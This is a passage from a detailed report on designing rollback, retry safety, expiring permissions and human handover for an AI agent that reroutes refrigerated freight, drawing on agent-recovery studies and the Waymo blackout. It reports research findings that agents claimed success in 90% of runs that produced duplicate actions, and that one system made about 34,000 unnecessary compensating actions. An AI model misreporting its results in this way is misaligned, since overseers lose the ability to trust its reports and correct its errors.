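| Tell the supermarket the new delivery time | Irreversible | Send a correction | 5 | 11 |
| Update the stock plan | Reversible | Restore the old date | 12 | 12 |

In the cancel-first order, the operating limits would require a planner to approve the truck cancellation, because the agent has no replacement. Suppose she approves it because the port really is closed. At step 7, the agent then finds no refrigerated space at the new port. In the reserve-first order, step 7 is the change to the customs papers, and the customs system rejects the change.

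| After the failure at step 7 | Cancel-first order | Reserve-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Original truck | Gone | Still booked |
| Old warehouse slot | Gone | Still reserved |
| Customs papers | Name a port the container cannot use | Name the original port |
| Supermarket | Expects a delivery that has no truck | Expects the original delivery |
| New arrangements | None | Refrigerated space, warehouse slot and truck |
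| Cost of going back | $60 for the papers, plus a new truck and slot if any are left | $150 to cancel the new truck |

A different action fails at step 7 in each order, but this does not affect the result. If the lack of refrigerated space were the only fault, the reserve-first order would stop at step 4 with nothing to pay.

With either order, the ship is still heading for a closed port. Keeping the original truck is useful only if the port may reopen before the ship docks. If it does reopen and the truck was cancelled first, the distributor has no truck to collect its container of chilled food.

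Reserving first also has drawbacks. If the agent books a second truck for each of the 120 containers and the port reopens the next morning, the cancellation fees come to $18,000. Other importers may reserve space at the new port in the same way, making it look full while much of it is empty.

### Rollback for language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to agents. Its system can compensate for a single failed operation. When a whole workflow fails, it can use a record of the dependencies between steps to undo several in sequence.

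*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moved recovery from the agent's reasoning to an ordinary program that logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally undoes the finished steps in reverse order. If developers have not specified the compensating actions that undo these steps, the program still uses a language model to identify them.

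In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The researchers made the third booking fail every time, so the agent had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent failed in all three runs, even with instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC twice. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.4, every system failed in all three runs. These are too few runs to tell which system is more reliable, but they show that a recovery log does not guarantee recovery.

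Compensation can also run out of control. In a scheduling test with a permanent machine fault, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. Perera and colleagues had removed its usual limits for this run, and they had also modified its published code after the code failed to work. Even so, the distributor should cap the number of compensating actions, as it does with orders.

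A more worrying weakness for freight is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensating action for it. If it found none for cancelling a truck, it would treat the cancellation as having changed nothing.

Some actions destroy the information needed to undo them. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool saves that information just before it acts. The distributor's harness could record the old warehouse slot's time and loading dock before the agent releases the slot.

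Payments and outside emails have no such remedy, so some systems delay them. *Cordon* (2026) holds irreversible effects until it can validate the whole task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on 500 failed tasks that should not have sent their final email. The email still went out in 80% of the tasks with sagas alone and in 40% with restarts from a saved checkpoint. Atomix and two older methods sent none, but the older methods needed more code for each tool.

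When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong label, Atomix sent it in 60% of the failed tasks. The distributor's table is therefore reliable only if the labels in its second column are correct. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that a common protocol for connecting agents to tools lets developers mark a tool as destructive or safe to repeat, but these marks are only advisory. The distributor should keep its own labels in the harness.

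Holding actions back works less well when a task has several irreversible steps. If the shipping line confirms the new port but the message to the supermarket then fails, no software at the distributor can undo the first step. Mohammadi and colleagues say that only a shared commit procedure in the outside systems could prevent this, and ordinary email and booking systems do not have one. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions it had released.

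Most of these tests used simulated services. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says rollback is the part of its design furthest from what current production systems can do.

### Timeouts and duplicate orders

A timeout limits how long a program waits for a reply. An expired timeout does not show whether the carrier never received the agent's booking request, accepted it but the reply was lost, or is still processing it.

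A request identifier is a unique code that the agent sends with a request and repeats on every retry. The carrier acts on each code at most once and answers any repeat with the original result.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and support tickets. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing and they sent the request again. When the network delivered a single request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs.

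Li proved that checking alone cannot solve the problem of a request still in progress. If one request has been lost and another is only delayed, every check gives the same result for both until the delayed one takes effect. An agent that eventually resends the lost request will also resend the delayed one if the delay is long enough, creating a duplicate. Waiting prevents this reliably only if the agent waits longer than any request can take, and few services publish such a limit. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait left duplicates in 16% of runs.

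Identifiers worked better, reducing duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs when every service accepted them. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without an identifier or changed the identifier when retrying. The harness should therefore create the identifier and attach it to every attempt.

Agents also did fairly well when a service gave them no way to check whether an action had gone through. The strongest models usually asked a human operator in this case. They duplicated 13% of actions, compared with about 30% when they could look up the result but had no identifier to use. A lookup that misses requests in progress can therefore be worse than no lookup. Planners cannot rely on agents to report the mistake, since agents claimed success in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

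An identifier has no effect if the carrier ignores it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 business tasks, only three of which used services that honoured identifiers. When every service honoured them, recovery after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97% on tasks that two commercial models could complete without a fault.

With plain retries, the same two models recovered in 78% of cases when the fault came before the action took effect, but in only 21% when it came afterwards. On four compound tasks interrupted partway through, no runs recovered with either plain retries or identifiers. Checking what already existed allowed recovery on one of the four tasks. On another, a lock left behind by the failed attempt blocked the next attempt. The distributor should therefore request a truck and refrigerated space separately, so that each request either succeeds or fails as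 a whole.

### Retry storms and circuit breakers

Retries can overload the service that receives them, which engineers call a retry storm. Suppose the agent tries a booking three times, the harness sends each attempt three times, and the program that connects to the carrier sends each of those requests three times. One booking becomes 27 requests, and bookings for 120 containers produce 3,240. A carrier's computer that has just restarted may fail again under the load.

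To prevent a retry storm, only one layer should retry, and it should wait longer after each attempt, with some random variation so that requests do not arrive together. Hidden retries also cause duplicate actions. In Li's tests, every action happened exactly once in 72% of runs without a layer that retried automatically, and in 50% of runs with one.

A circuit breaker blocks all requests to a service after repeated failures. For example, the harness might stop contacting a carrier after five failures in a row, wait ten minutes and then send one test request. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes.

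The breaker can react to the wrong fault. Five bookings with the same invalid port code would cut off a carrier whose system works. The breaker will not react when a service returns wrong answers with a success code. It can also block compensating actions. If the agent has an hour left to release refrigerated space without charge, blocking every request may cost the distributor money. The harness can use the most urgent cancellation as its test request.

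### Permissions that expire

A stop command works only if it reaches the agent. A lease is a permission to act that expires after a short period, such as 15 minutes, unless the harness renews it. If the monitoring program crashes, the lease expires and the agent stops without a command.

A lease gives little protection if a program renews it automatically. Before renewing it, the harness should confirm that the data feeds are fresh and that a planner is on duty. A carrier may also act on a request that the agent sent just before the lease ran out.

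If a permission expires in the middle of a reroute, the agent may also lose the authority to undo its own work. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that permission to take an action should include permission to take the compensating action that reverses it. Otherwise, when a task passes to another company's agent, that agent has no authority to reverse it. The distributor could let the permission to make new bookings expire after 15 minutes and the permission to cancel them expire after a day.

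### Saved state

After a crash, the harness must be able to determine how far each reroute had got. It should save the exact request and its identifier before sending the request, and save the result afterwards. If it saved only the result, a crash after the request was sent but before the result was saved could leave a truck booking with no record, and the agent would book another truck.

*Agent libOS* (2026) points out that even a complete record does not prevent duplicates by itself. Restoring the agent's memory does not withdraw a request that has already been sent. A language model may also write a slightly different request after a restart, and *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* warns that such a retry is unsafe. For instance, if the agent changes the collection time from 9:00 to 9:15, the carrier may accept the new request as a second booking. The harness should resend the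 saved request with its original identifier instead of having the model write a new one.

Saved state can also go out of date, because a planner or carrier may change the plan while the system is down. The harness should compare its record with the carrier's and the warehouse's before it resumes, and treat the outcome of any request without a recorded result as unknown.

### What software cannot undo

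A compensating action can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem noted that running it again may produce the same error, leaving the system unable to finish or abandon the saga. They suggested using a different version of the action or having a person repair the fault. They considered manual repair inelegant but practical, partly because a stalled saga locks no records, so other work can continue.

A stalled reroute is more urgent than a stalled database task because the container is using fuel to stay cold and the free reservation at the new port lapses after 24 hours. Each compensating action therefore needs a deadline and a limit on attempts, and it goes to a planner if it reaches either.

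Some losses have no compensating action. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a missile launch. For a letter sent by mistake, they suggest sending a second letter to explain the first, but the recipient has still read the first one. If the agent cancels space on a ship and restores the booking after the cargo deadline, every record may look correct while the ship leaves without the container. Restoring refrigeration doesn't save yoghurt that has been warm for a day. A supplier who receives three orders and two cancellations in an afternoon may insist on a phone call before accepting the next order, even if the distributor has paid all the fees.

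For irreversible steps, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that a system owes its user "not a rollback but a decision". At the distributor, the cheapest time for a planner to make that decision is just before the shipping line receives its instruction, when withdrawing costs about $210 for the truck and the papers. After that, her choices depend on where the container lands and how long the food will keep. For example, she might sell the food near the new port if no truck can bring it home in time.

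## Giving a person what they need to take over

Just before the shipping line receives its instruction, a planner has to decide whether the container should go to the new port. She hasn't followed the reroute, and other containers may be waiting for her. If the handover message is poor, she will spend most of her time finding out what happened.

### What the message should contain

Hospitals face a similar problem at every change of shift. Many use standard formats, such as I-PASS and SBAR, that prompt staff to cover the same points each time. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which medical errors fell after hospitals introduced such formats. Most of those studies counted errors without examining the handover reports, so they don't show which points matter most.

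Bishop and colleagues also draw on a model that divides awareness of a situation into perceiving facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. A list of the agent's tool calls would give the planner only facts, such as that the port is closed. She also needs to know that the container's truck will be waiting at a locked gate and that the shipping line stops accepting changes at 4 p.m.

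*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes giving the person the whole conversation log, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task, along with a readable summary of why the agent stopped. The summary is useful, but a planner with ten minutes can't read the log, so the distributor should put the log behind a link.

The person taking over also needs to know where each fact came from. In Bishop and colleagues' experiment, people did part of a task under time pressure and then wrote a report for a successor. A program combined each report with the system's log, marked the source of every fact and flagged contradictions. Across 13 cases, the combined reports preserved more useful information than either source alone. They also contained much less misinformation than summaries that a language model wrote directly from the same two sources. The researchers estimated usefulness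 from how much searching a report would save, and nobody took over the tasks.

The distributor can have the harness fill in the facts from its own records and put the agent's comments under a separate heading. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of this division for coding agents. The recorded part lists the changed files and the latest test result, while the model's notes cover its understanding of the problem and its remaining doubts.

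Handoffs can also omit rules. In the tasks in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a source record specifies who can resolve a problem, which actions remain forbidden and which fallback is allowed. One language model writes a handoff, and another acts on it without access to the full record, so a rule the first model leaves out may never reach the second. The harness should therefore copy the relevant operating limits into the message word for word.

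Even a correct record may not prevent a mistake. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) reports that a receiving model can repeat an operation that the handoff correctly lists as complete. A hurried planner might make the same mistake and book a second truck. The harness should show her the existing booking number and warn her before she makes another booking.

Finally, someone has to accept the task. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a task is transferred only when the recipient accepts it. At the distributor, the harness should keep contacting planners until one accepts, because a delivered message may still be unread.

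### A bad message and a good one

Suppose the port closes at 10 a.m. and the planner receives this:

> Exception in reroute workflow, container 47. Port status anomaly detected. Confidence 0.62. Please review and advise.

The person who receives the agent's message can't tell from it what the agent has already done, what she has to decide or how long she has. She may have to open five systems to find out, and 119 similar messages may follow.

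A better message puts the decision first. The details are invented and continue the 12-step reroute, which the agent has paused after step 7.

| Part | Message sent at 12:20 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should container 47 unload at the new port? Please answer by 2 p.m. |
| Trigger | The port authority closed the original port at 10 a.m. |
| Done so far | The agent reserved refrigerated space and a warehouse slot, booked a truck and changed the customs papers. Reversing this costs $210. |
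| Cannot be undone | Nothing yet. Once the shipping line confirms the new port, there is no way back. |
| Still running | The ship docks at 8 a.m. tomorrow. The original truck booking stands. The free reservation for refrigerated space lapses at noon tomorrow. |
| Verified | The port authority and the shipping line both confirm the closure. The shipping line gave the ship's position at 12:05 p.m. |
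| Not verified | One carrier's email predicts that the port will reopen tomorrow. The terminal's feed has not changed since 9:55 a.m. |
| Option A | Unload at the new port. This costs $2,000 more than the original plan, and the food arrives on Thursday. |
| Option B | Keep the original port. This costs $210, plus up to $40,000 of spoiled food if the port stays closed. |
| Limits | Nobody may cancel the original truck until the shipping line confirms the new port. Air freight needs separate approval. |
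| If nobody answers | The harness phones the other planner at 1:20 p.m. and the operations manager at 1:40 p.m. At 2 p.m. it carries out option A. |

CHAP also uses defaults. In one of its examples, a customer with two orders mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a person a question with a fixed set of answers and uses a default if no reply comes in time.

The distributor has to choose its defaults in advance, because doing nothing is also a choice. Option A costs $2,000 whatever happens, while option B costs $210 plus another $40,000 if the port stays closed. Option A is cheaper on average if the chance of that is more than 4.5% ($1,790 ÷ $40,000). The distributor can therefore approve option A as the default even though nobody can reverse it.

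### The time budget

A handover can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The container has six hours, from the closure at 10 a.m. until the shipping line stops accepting changes at 4 p.m.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The harness reads the port notice (up to 120), the agent prepares the message (20), and the planner opens it (20) | 160 |
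| Understand | The planner reads the message and checks one doubtful fact | 7 |
| Decide | She chooses an option | 3 |
| Act | The shipping line receives and confirms the change | 90 |
| Total | | 260 |

This leaves 100 of the 360 minutes spare. Most of the other 260 minutes pass before the planner knows about the problem, so checking port notices every 15 minutes would save up to 105 minutes, far more than she could save by reading faster. The alarm for missing departures would be too slow on its own, because it goes off only after six hours without a departure, which is the full 360 minutes.

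The message should say when an answer is needed rather than when the harm would occur. Confirmation takes 90 minutes, so 2:30 p.m. is the latest safe time to reach the shipping line. Asking for an answer by 2 p.m. leaves half an hour to try again if the first attempt fails.

The bad message might still be adequate for a single container. If the planner needs 30 minutes instead of ten, the total rises only to 280 minutes. But if all 120 containers had the same deadline, each planner would have 110 minutes between opening the first message and the last safe moment. The two planners could decide 22 cases with good messages but only 6 with bad ones, and the default would apply to the rest.

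The harness can save more time by grouping containers that need the same decision. If the 120 containers were on eight ships, the planners might need to make only eight decisions, with a separate list of containers whose food will spoil sooner. Queues still form when the cases differ, so the distributor needs enough staff to handle them.

### Rules, language models and people

Handing over also assumes that the planner will decide better than the agent. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this for stock orders in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. They first compared language models with a mathematical formula from operations research, a base-stock rule with a cap on each order.

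Their benchmark has 1,320 cases, each covering one product for about 50 periods. In 720 cases, the researchers generated the demand from ten patterns, such as steady sales, a sudden jump or a gradual decline. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or at random. In the random cases, a quarter of orders never arrive.

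The score is profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with no stock left over. Losses count as zero. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Method | All cases | Random or lost deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Language model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Model estimates demand and lead time, rule calculates the order | 0.501 | 0.218 |
| Rule recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.385 |

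When deliveries were reliable, letting the model make the estimates and the rule calculate the order worked best. This helped most when demand moved steadily in one direction. For a rising trend, it scored 0.791, compared with 0.626 for the rule alone.

With stable demand, the rule alone scored best, at 0.802 against 0.653 for the model alone. The model sometimes treated random variation as a pattern. In one case with average demand of 100, it interpreted sales of 145 in one period as a rise in demand, but sales in the next five periods were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

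The model was more useful when orders disappeared. In one case, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. The model identified several shipments as long overdue, counted only 390 units and ordered 210 more.

The model alone responded less to costs than the rule did. As shortages became more expensive relative to leftover stock, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the rule, but only from 74% to 76% under the model alone.

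The benefit of combining the rule with a model also depended on which model was used. When the rule recommended and the model decided, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.514. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.461, almost the same as it did alone.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to rules because the rule tested could not write off a lost order or detect a change in demand, though ordinary programs can do both. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that statistical methods could detect some changes, but argue that no single standard method handles all ten patterns.

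They then ran a preregistered experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. In a classroom, 69 people played up to three ordering games, working with the software in a different way in each game.

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Model, after seeing the rule's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |
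| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People improved on the software when they made the final decision, but occasional guidance gave no better results than leaving the model alone. This supports asking a planner to decide a specific case instead of sending the agent general advice. The researchers note that stronger models or better ways to give guidance could change the result.

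People departed from the model's advice most after jumps in demand, at changes of season and when orders went missing. In the game with lost orders, the model sometimes followed the rule and counted goods that would never arrive, while people ordered more. A distributor would need the same correction if its containers were stuck at a closed port.

The researchers compared the spread of scores with and without the model's advice, because a higher average could mean only that weaker players copied the model while stronger players ignored it. They calculated that at least 30–60% of people, depending on the game, did better with the advice than they would have done with the rule's recommendation, and better than the model did alone. The average benefit over the better of those two alternatives for each person was clearly positive in only one of the three games.

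The players managed one product at a time, but the distributor's planners have 200 products and other work. Nobody played without a recommendation, so the experiment can't show how people would have ordered on their own.

### When overrides helped and when they cost money

Studies of working companies give mixed results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule its software. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. Overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

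*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) found the opposite overall effect in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. Letting merchants adjust the forecast used by the ordering program raised profit by 4.92% compared with automation alone. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report in the appendix that the experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The tenth of products with the highest total margin produced about two-thirds of the benefit, and adjustments to some low-margin products slightly reduced profit. Forecast errors fell by more than half for growing products but barely changed for established ones.

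The results may differ because of what the merchants could change. In the later experiment they corrected an input, and the program still calculated the order. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments may differ in other ways, but it fits Baek and colleagues' results for reliable deliveries. A distributor could likewise ask planners to correct the lead time or expected demand, then let the formula recalculate the order.

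Some overrides reveal costs that the software ignores. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar et al., 2010) analysed 19,417 product-store combinations at a supermarket chain. Managers often moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, apparently to allow for the work of handling deliveries and the extra sales from fuller shelves. The researchers then built a method that learned from these changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with similar stock levels.

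People also depart from software's instructions when they are hard to follow. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers at Alibaba's warehouses did so for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Some packers knew something the software didn't, while others couldn't or wouldn't carry out a complicated packing plan. The researchers changed the program to predict when packers would switch to a larger box and adjust its instructions in advance. Among the packages it targeted, the share switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

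Many human adjustments to forecasts don't help. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Increases were more likely to do harm, while reductions usually helped, especially large ones. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who postponed recommended orders and placed others when the system had recommended none.

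*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that overrides helped when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, but could do harm when managers were under pressure from other people or had the wrong incentives. During a port closure, the planner may have information that the forecast lacks, but the largest supermarket may also be phoning her to demand stock. The distributor should ask her to record a reason for each override, such as "terminal confirms closure until Friday", and later check whether overrides made for such reasons led to better decisions.

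### Whether to show the agent's recommendation

If the message began with "Recommended: unload at the new port," the planner might look for reasons to agree instead of weighing the options herself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Anchoring is a related tendency to give too much weight to the first suggestion or figure one sees.

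In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to each estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates, some of which were wrong. They had limited time for half the images in each round.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but experts abandoned a correct earlier judgement after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, though the resulting errors were larger. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 7% may be ordinary variation in the experts' judgement.

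A planner may be especially likely to rely too much on the system during a port closure. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites earlier research in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. The distributor's planners will have seen weeks of good routes before the port closes.

There is still a reasonable case for showing the recommendation. In Baek and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the model's advice and reasons before deciding did best. Seeing the reasons can also help a person spot a mistake, such as the agent expecting the port to reopen because of a single email. Giving weight to advice isn't necessarily a bias. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards good, independent advice is generally rational.

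Whether the agent's advice helps or harms a planner depends on how often it is wrong in the cases it hands over. In an invented example, a planner working alone gets 10 of 100 difficult reroutes wrong. A correct recommendation prevents two-thirds of her mistakes, while a wrong one misleads her in 10% of the cases she would have got right. If the agent is right in 60 of the 100 cases, its advice prevents 4 mistakes and causes about 4. If it is right in only 30, its advice prevents 2 and causes about 6, so she makes about 14 mistakes instead of 10.

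The distributor could therefore show the agent's recommendation immediately in the kinds of cases where the agent has a good record. In unfamiliar cases, such as a port closure, the planner could review the facts and options and make her own choice before seeing the agent's. If the choices differ, she can check the fact behind the difference. This might take an extra minute, which the six-hour budget allows for one container but perhaps not for the last few in a queue.

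Hiding the agent's recommendation only partly works, because the planner can still guess it. In the example, the agent has already booked a truck from the new port, and the default is option A. To see how the planner would decide without that influence, the distributor could give her a few reroutes that a colleague has already settled. She would see the original facts but not the agent's bookings, and the distributor could then compare her choices with the agent's.

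## Keeping enough capable people available

A good handover message is useless if nobody has time to read it. The distributor's two planners can easily manage an ordinary day's alarms, but a port closure creates several days of work in one morning. The planners also need to know how to do that work, and they may lose the skill if the agent normally does it.

### Why the average workload misleads

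Suppose each case takes a planner 15 minutes, with ten spent on review and five on entering the decision and telling the carrier. The 23 alarms that the distributor's detector raises on an ordinary day then take just under six of the two planners' combined 16 working hours. When the port closes, the 120 stranded containers add 30 hours of work. The ordinary alarms continue, which leaves the planners about ten hours a day for the closure, so the backlog would last three days.

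A manager who plans for the average day will miss this problem. If a port closes once a year, its 120 cases add only about five minutes of work per day on average, which seems too little to justify arranging extra help.

Grouping the containers by ship saves most of this time. The planners then make ten decisions, one for each of the eight ships and one for each of two groups of food that will spoil soonest. At 30 minutes per decision, two planners splitting the work take two and a half hours.

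Even that may be too slow if every container has the same deadline. In the earlier example, each planner had 110 minutes to decide. In that time, two planners could settle 14 separate cases or make six joint decisions covering about 72 containers.

### A queueing formula for ordinary days

Some cases have to wait even on an ordinary day, because alarms don't arrive at even intervals. If two planners share one queue, the average wait before one of them starts on a case is

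wait = s × ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

where s is the average time per case and ρ is the share of the planners' time that the cases take up. The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that most cases are short and a few are long, and that the planners have no other work.

| Alarms in a day | Share of planners' time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
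| 23 | 36% | 2 minutes |
| 40 | 63% | 10 minutes |
| 51 | 80% | 26 minutes |
| 58 | 91% | 69 minutes |

The wait rises steeply as the planners' spare time runs out. If one planner is on holiday, the formula becomes s × ρ / (1 − ρ). The other planner is then busy only 72% of the time, but the average wait for the same 23 alarms rises from 2 minutes to 38.

The formula fails for a surge because one event causes all 120 cases, so they don't arrive independently, and they arrive faster than people can deal with them. The formula works only when ρ is below 1. Two planners together can finish eight cases an hour, so if 120 arrive within an hour, ρ is 15 and the formula gives a negative wait. Using the yearly average workload would give a wait of about 2 minutes, which is a worse error because it looks plausible.

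The distributor can estimate how long a surge will take to clear by multiplying the number of cases by the time per case and dividing by the number of people. Staff finish the last of the 120 separate cases after 15 hours, and the average case waits more than seven hours before anyone looks at it.

### The Waymo outage of 20 December 2025

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has already had a surge like this. Its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer.

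On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog added to street congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose far above usual, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

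Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, which is higher than the number of cars because one car could stop several times.

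The delays left at least three cars in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco. The outage had therefore overloaded both the Waymo staff who responded to the cars and those who answered the hotline.

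The cause was unclear at first. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote workers. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* reports that a Waymo spokesperson partly supported this, saying the effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the number of requests. Both may have contributed, but the filing gives no figures for response times or lost connections.

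Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had problems. Waymo suspended it almost an hour after the surge began, which somewhat supports his criticism. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case", since California often loses power.

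Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests another possible cause, which is poor management of requests for remote help. Smith has seen this at companies in the industry, and he warns that bad sorting and queueing can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He adds that some of the stopped cars were blocking each other, so the remote workers might have had to free them in a particular order. Smith presents this as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough detail to test it.

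### Staffing and changes after the outage

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, because the assistants don't watch the cars continuously and only respond to requests for advice.

If all 829 cars had asked a question at once and all 70 assistants had been free to answer, each assistant would have had about 12 questions. At an assumed 30 seconds per answer, the last car would have waited about six minutes. The real delay could have been longer, because the assistants also serve other cities. Fewer people can move a stopped vehicle. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team can do this.

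At a city hearing in March, a Waymo manager said the company could add assistants when demand rose. But KQED reports that another Waymo representative could not say how many extra people the company had hired for surges. Since July 2026, a state law has required operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo also reduced the need for assistants. Its filing describes an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there request help less often. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes a product director who said cars in such a region would not need to contact remote assistance about dark lights. This is probably a better remedy than more staff, because one decision replaces hundreds of answers. But it also removes a human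 check from each of those crossings, so a mistaken instruction would affect the whole region.

Other events can overload roadside crews rather than remote assistants. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that gridlock stranded Waymo cars again on 4 July 2026 and that some ran out of battery. Roadside crews and tow trucks had to clear them, since a remote assistant cannot recharge a battery.

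### What carries over to freight and stock

Waymo's outage shows that a cautious rule can fail when many cases trigger it at once. The company introduced the confirmation checks early on and later said it was refining them to match its current scale. A distributor has the same problem if it writes its "ask first" limits for an agent that makes 40 decisions a day and keeps them when the agent makes 400. Whenever the agent takes on more work, the distributor should recalculate how many handovers one port, carrier or data feed could cause.

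Rerouting containers could cause a problem similar to that of the blocked cars. If planners approve reroutes in order of arrival, the first 40 containers might take all the refrigerated space at the new port, even if some of them hold food that could have waited.

A car in an intersection needs an answer within minutes, but a container at sea can often wait for hours, so the distributor has time to group its cases. However, containers differ from one another more than dark traffic lights do, so one instruction is unlikely to settle all 120.

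A distributor that uses driverless trucks would also depend on the carrier's remote staff. An investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026), which included the truck developer Aurora, found that safety practices for remote assistance were inconsistent across the industry. The distributor should ask the carrier how many of its trucks could need help at once and how many people would be available to help.

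### Preparing for the surge

The distributor first has to recognise a surge early. If 23 alarms were spread at random over eight hours, ten or more would arrive in the same hour only about once in 150 working days. The harness can therefore treat ten handovers in an hour as a sign of a common cause and switch to a surge procedure without waiting for the planners to notice they are falling behind.

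The harness should then rank cases by both deadline and preventable loss. Suppose a planner has these three cases at 1 p.m., and each takes 15 minutes.

| Case | Deadline | Loss she can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1:15 p.m. | $400 |
| B | 1:20 p.m. | $40,000 |
| C | Tomorrow | $45,000 |

If she works in order of deadline, she finishes A in time but misses B and loses $40,000. If she works in order of loss, she starts with C and misses both A and B. The best order is B and then C, which loses only the $400 on A. The preventable loss is the difference between the outcome of her decision and the outcome if she does nothing, so a valuable container with a good default can go near the bottom of the list.

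Deciding on several containers at once saves the most time, but a single mistake can then send 12 containers to the wrong place. The planner can also miss an exception in a group, such as a container of fish on a ship full of cheese. The harness should therefore list every container whose food, deadline or customer differs from the rest, so that the planner can take those out before deciding.

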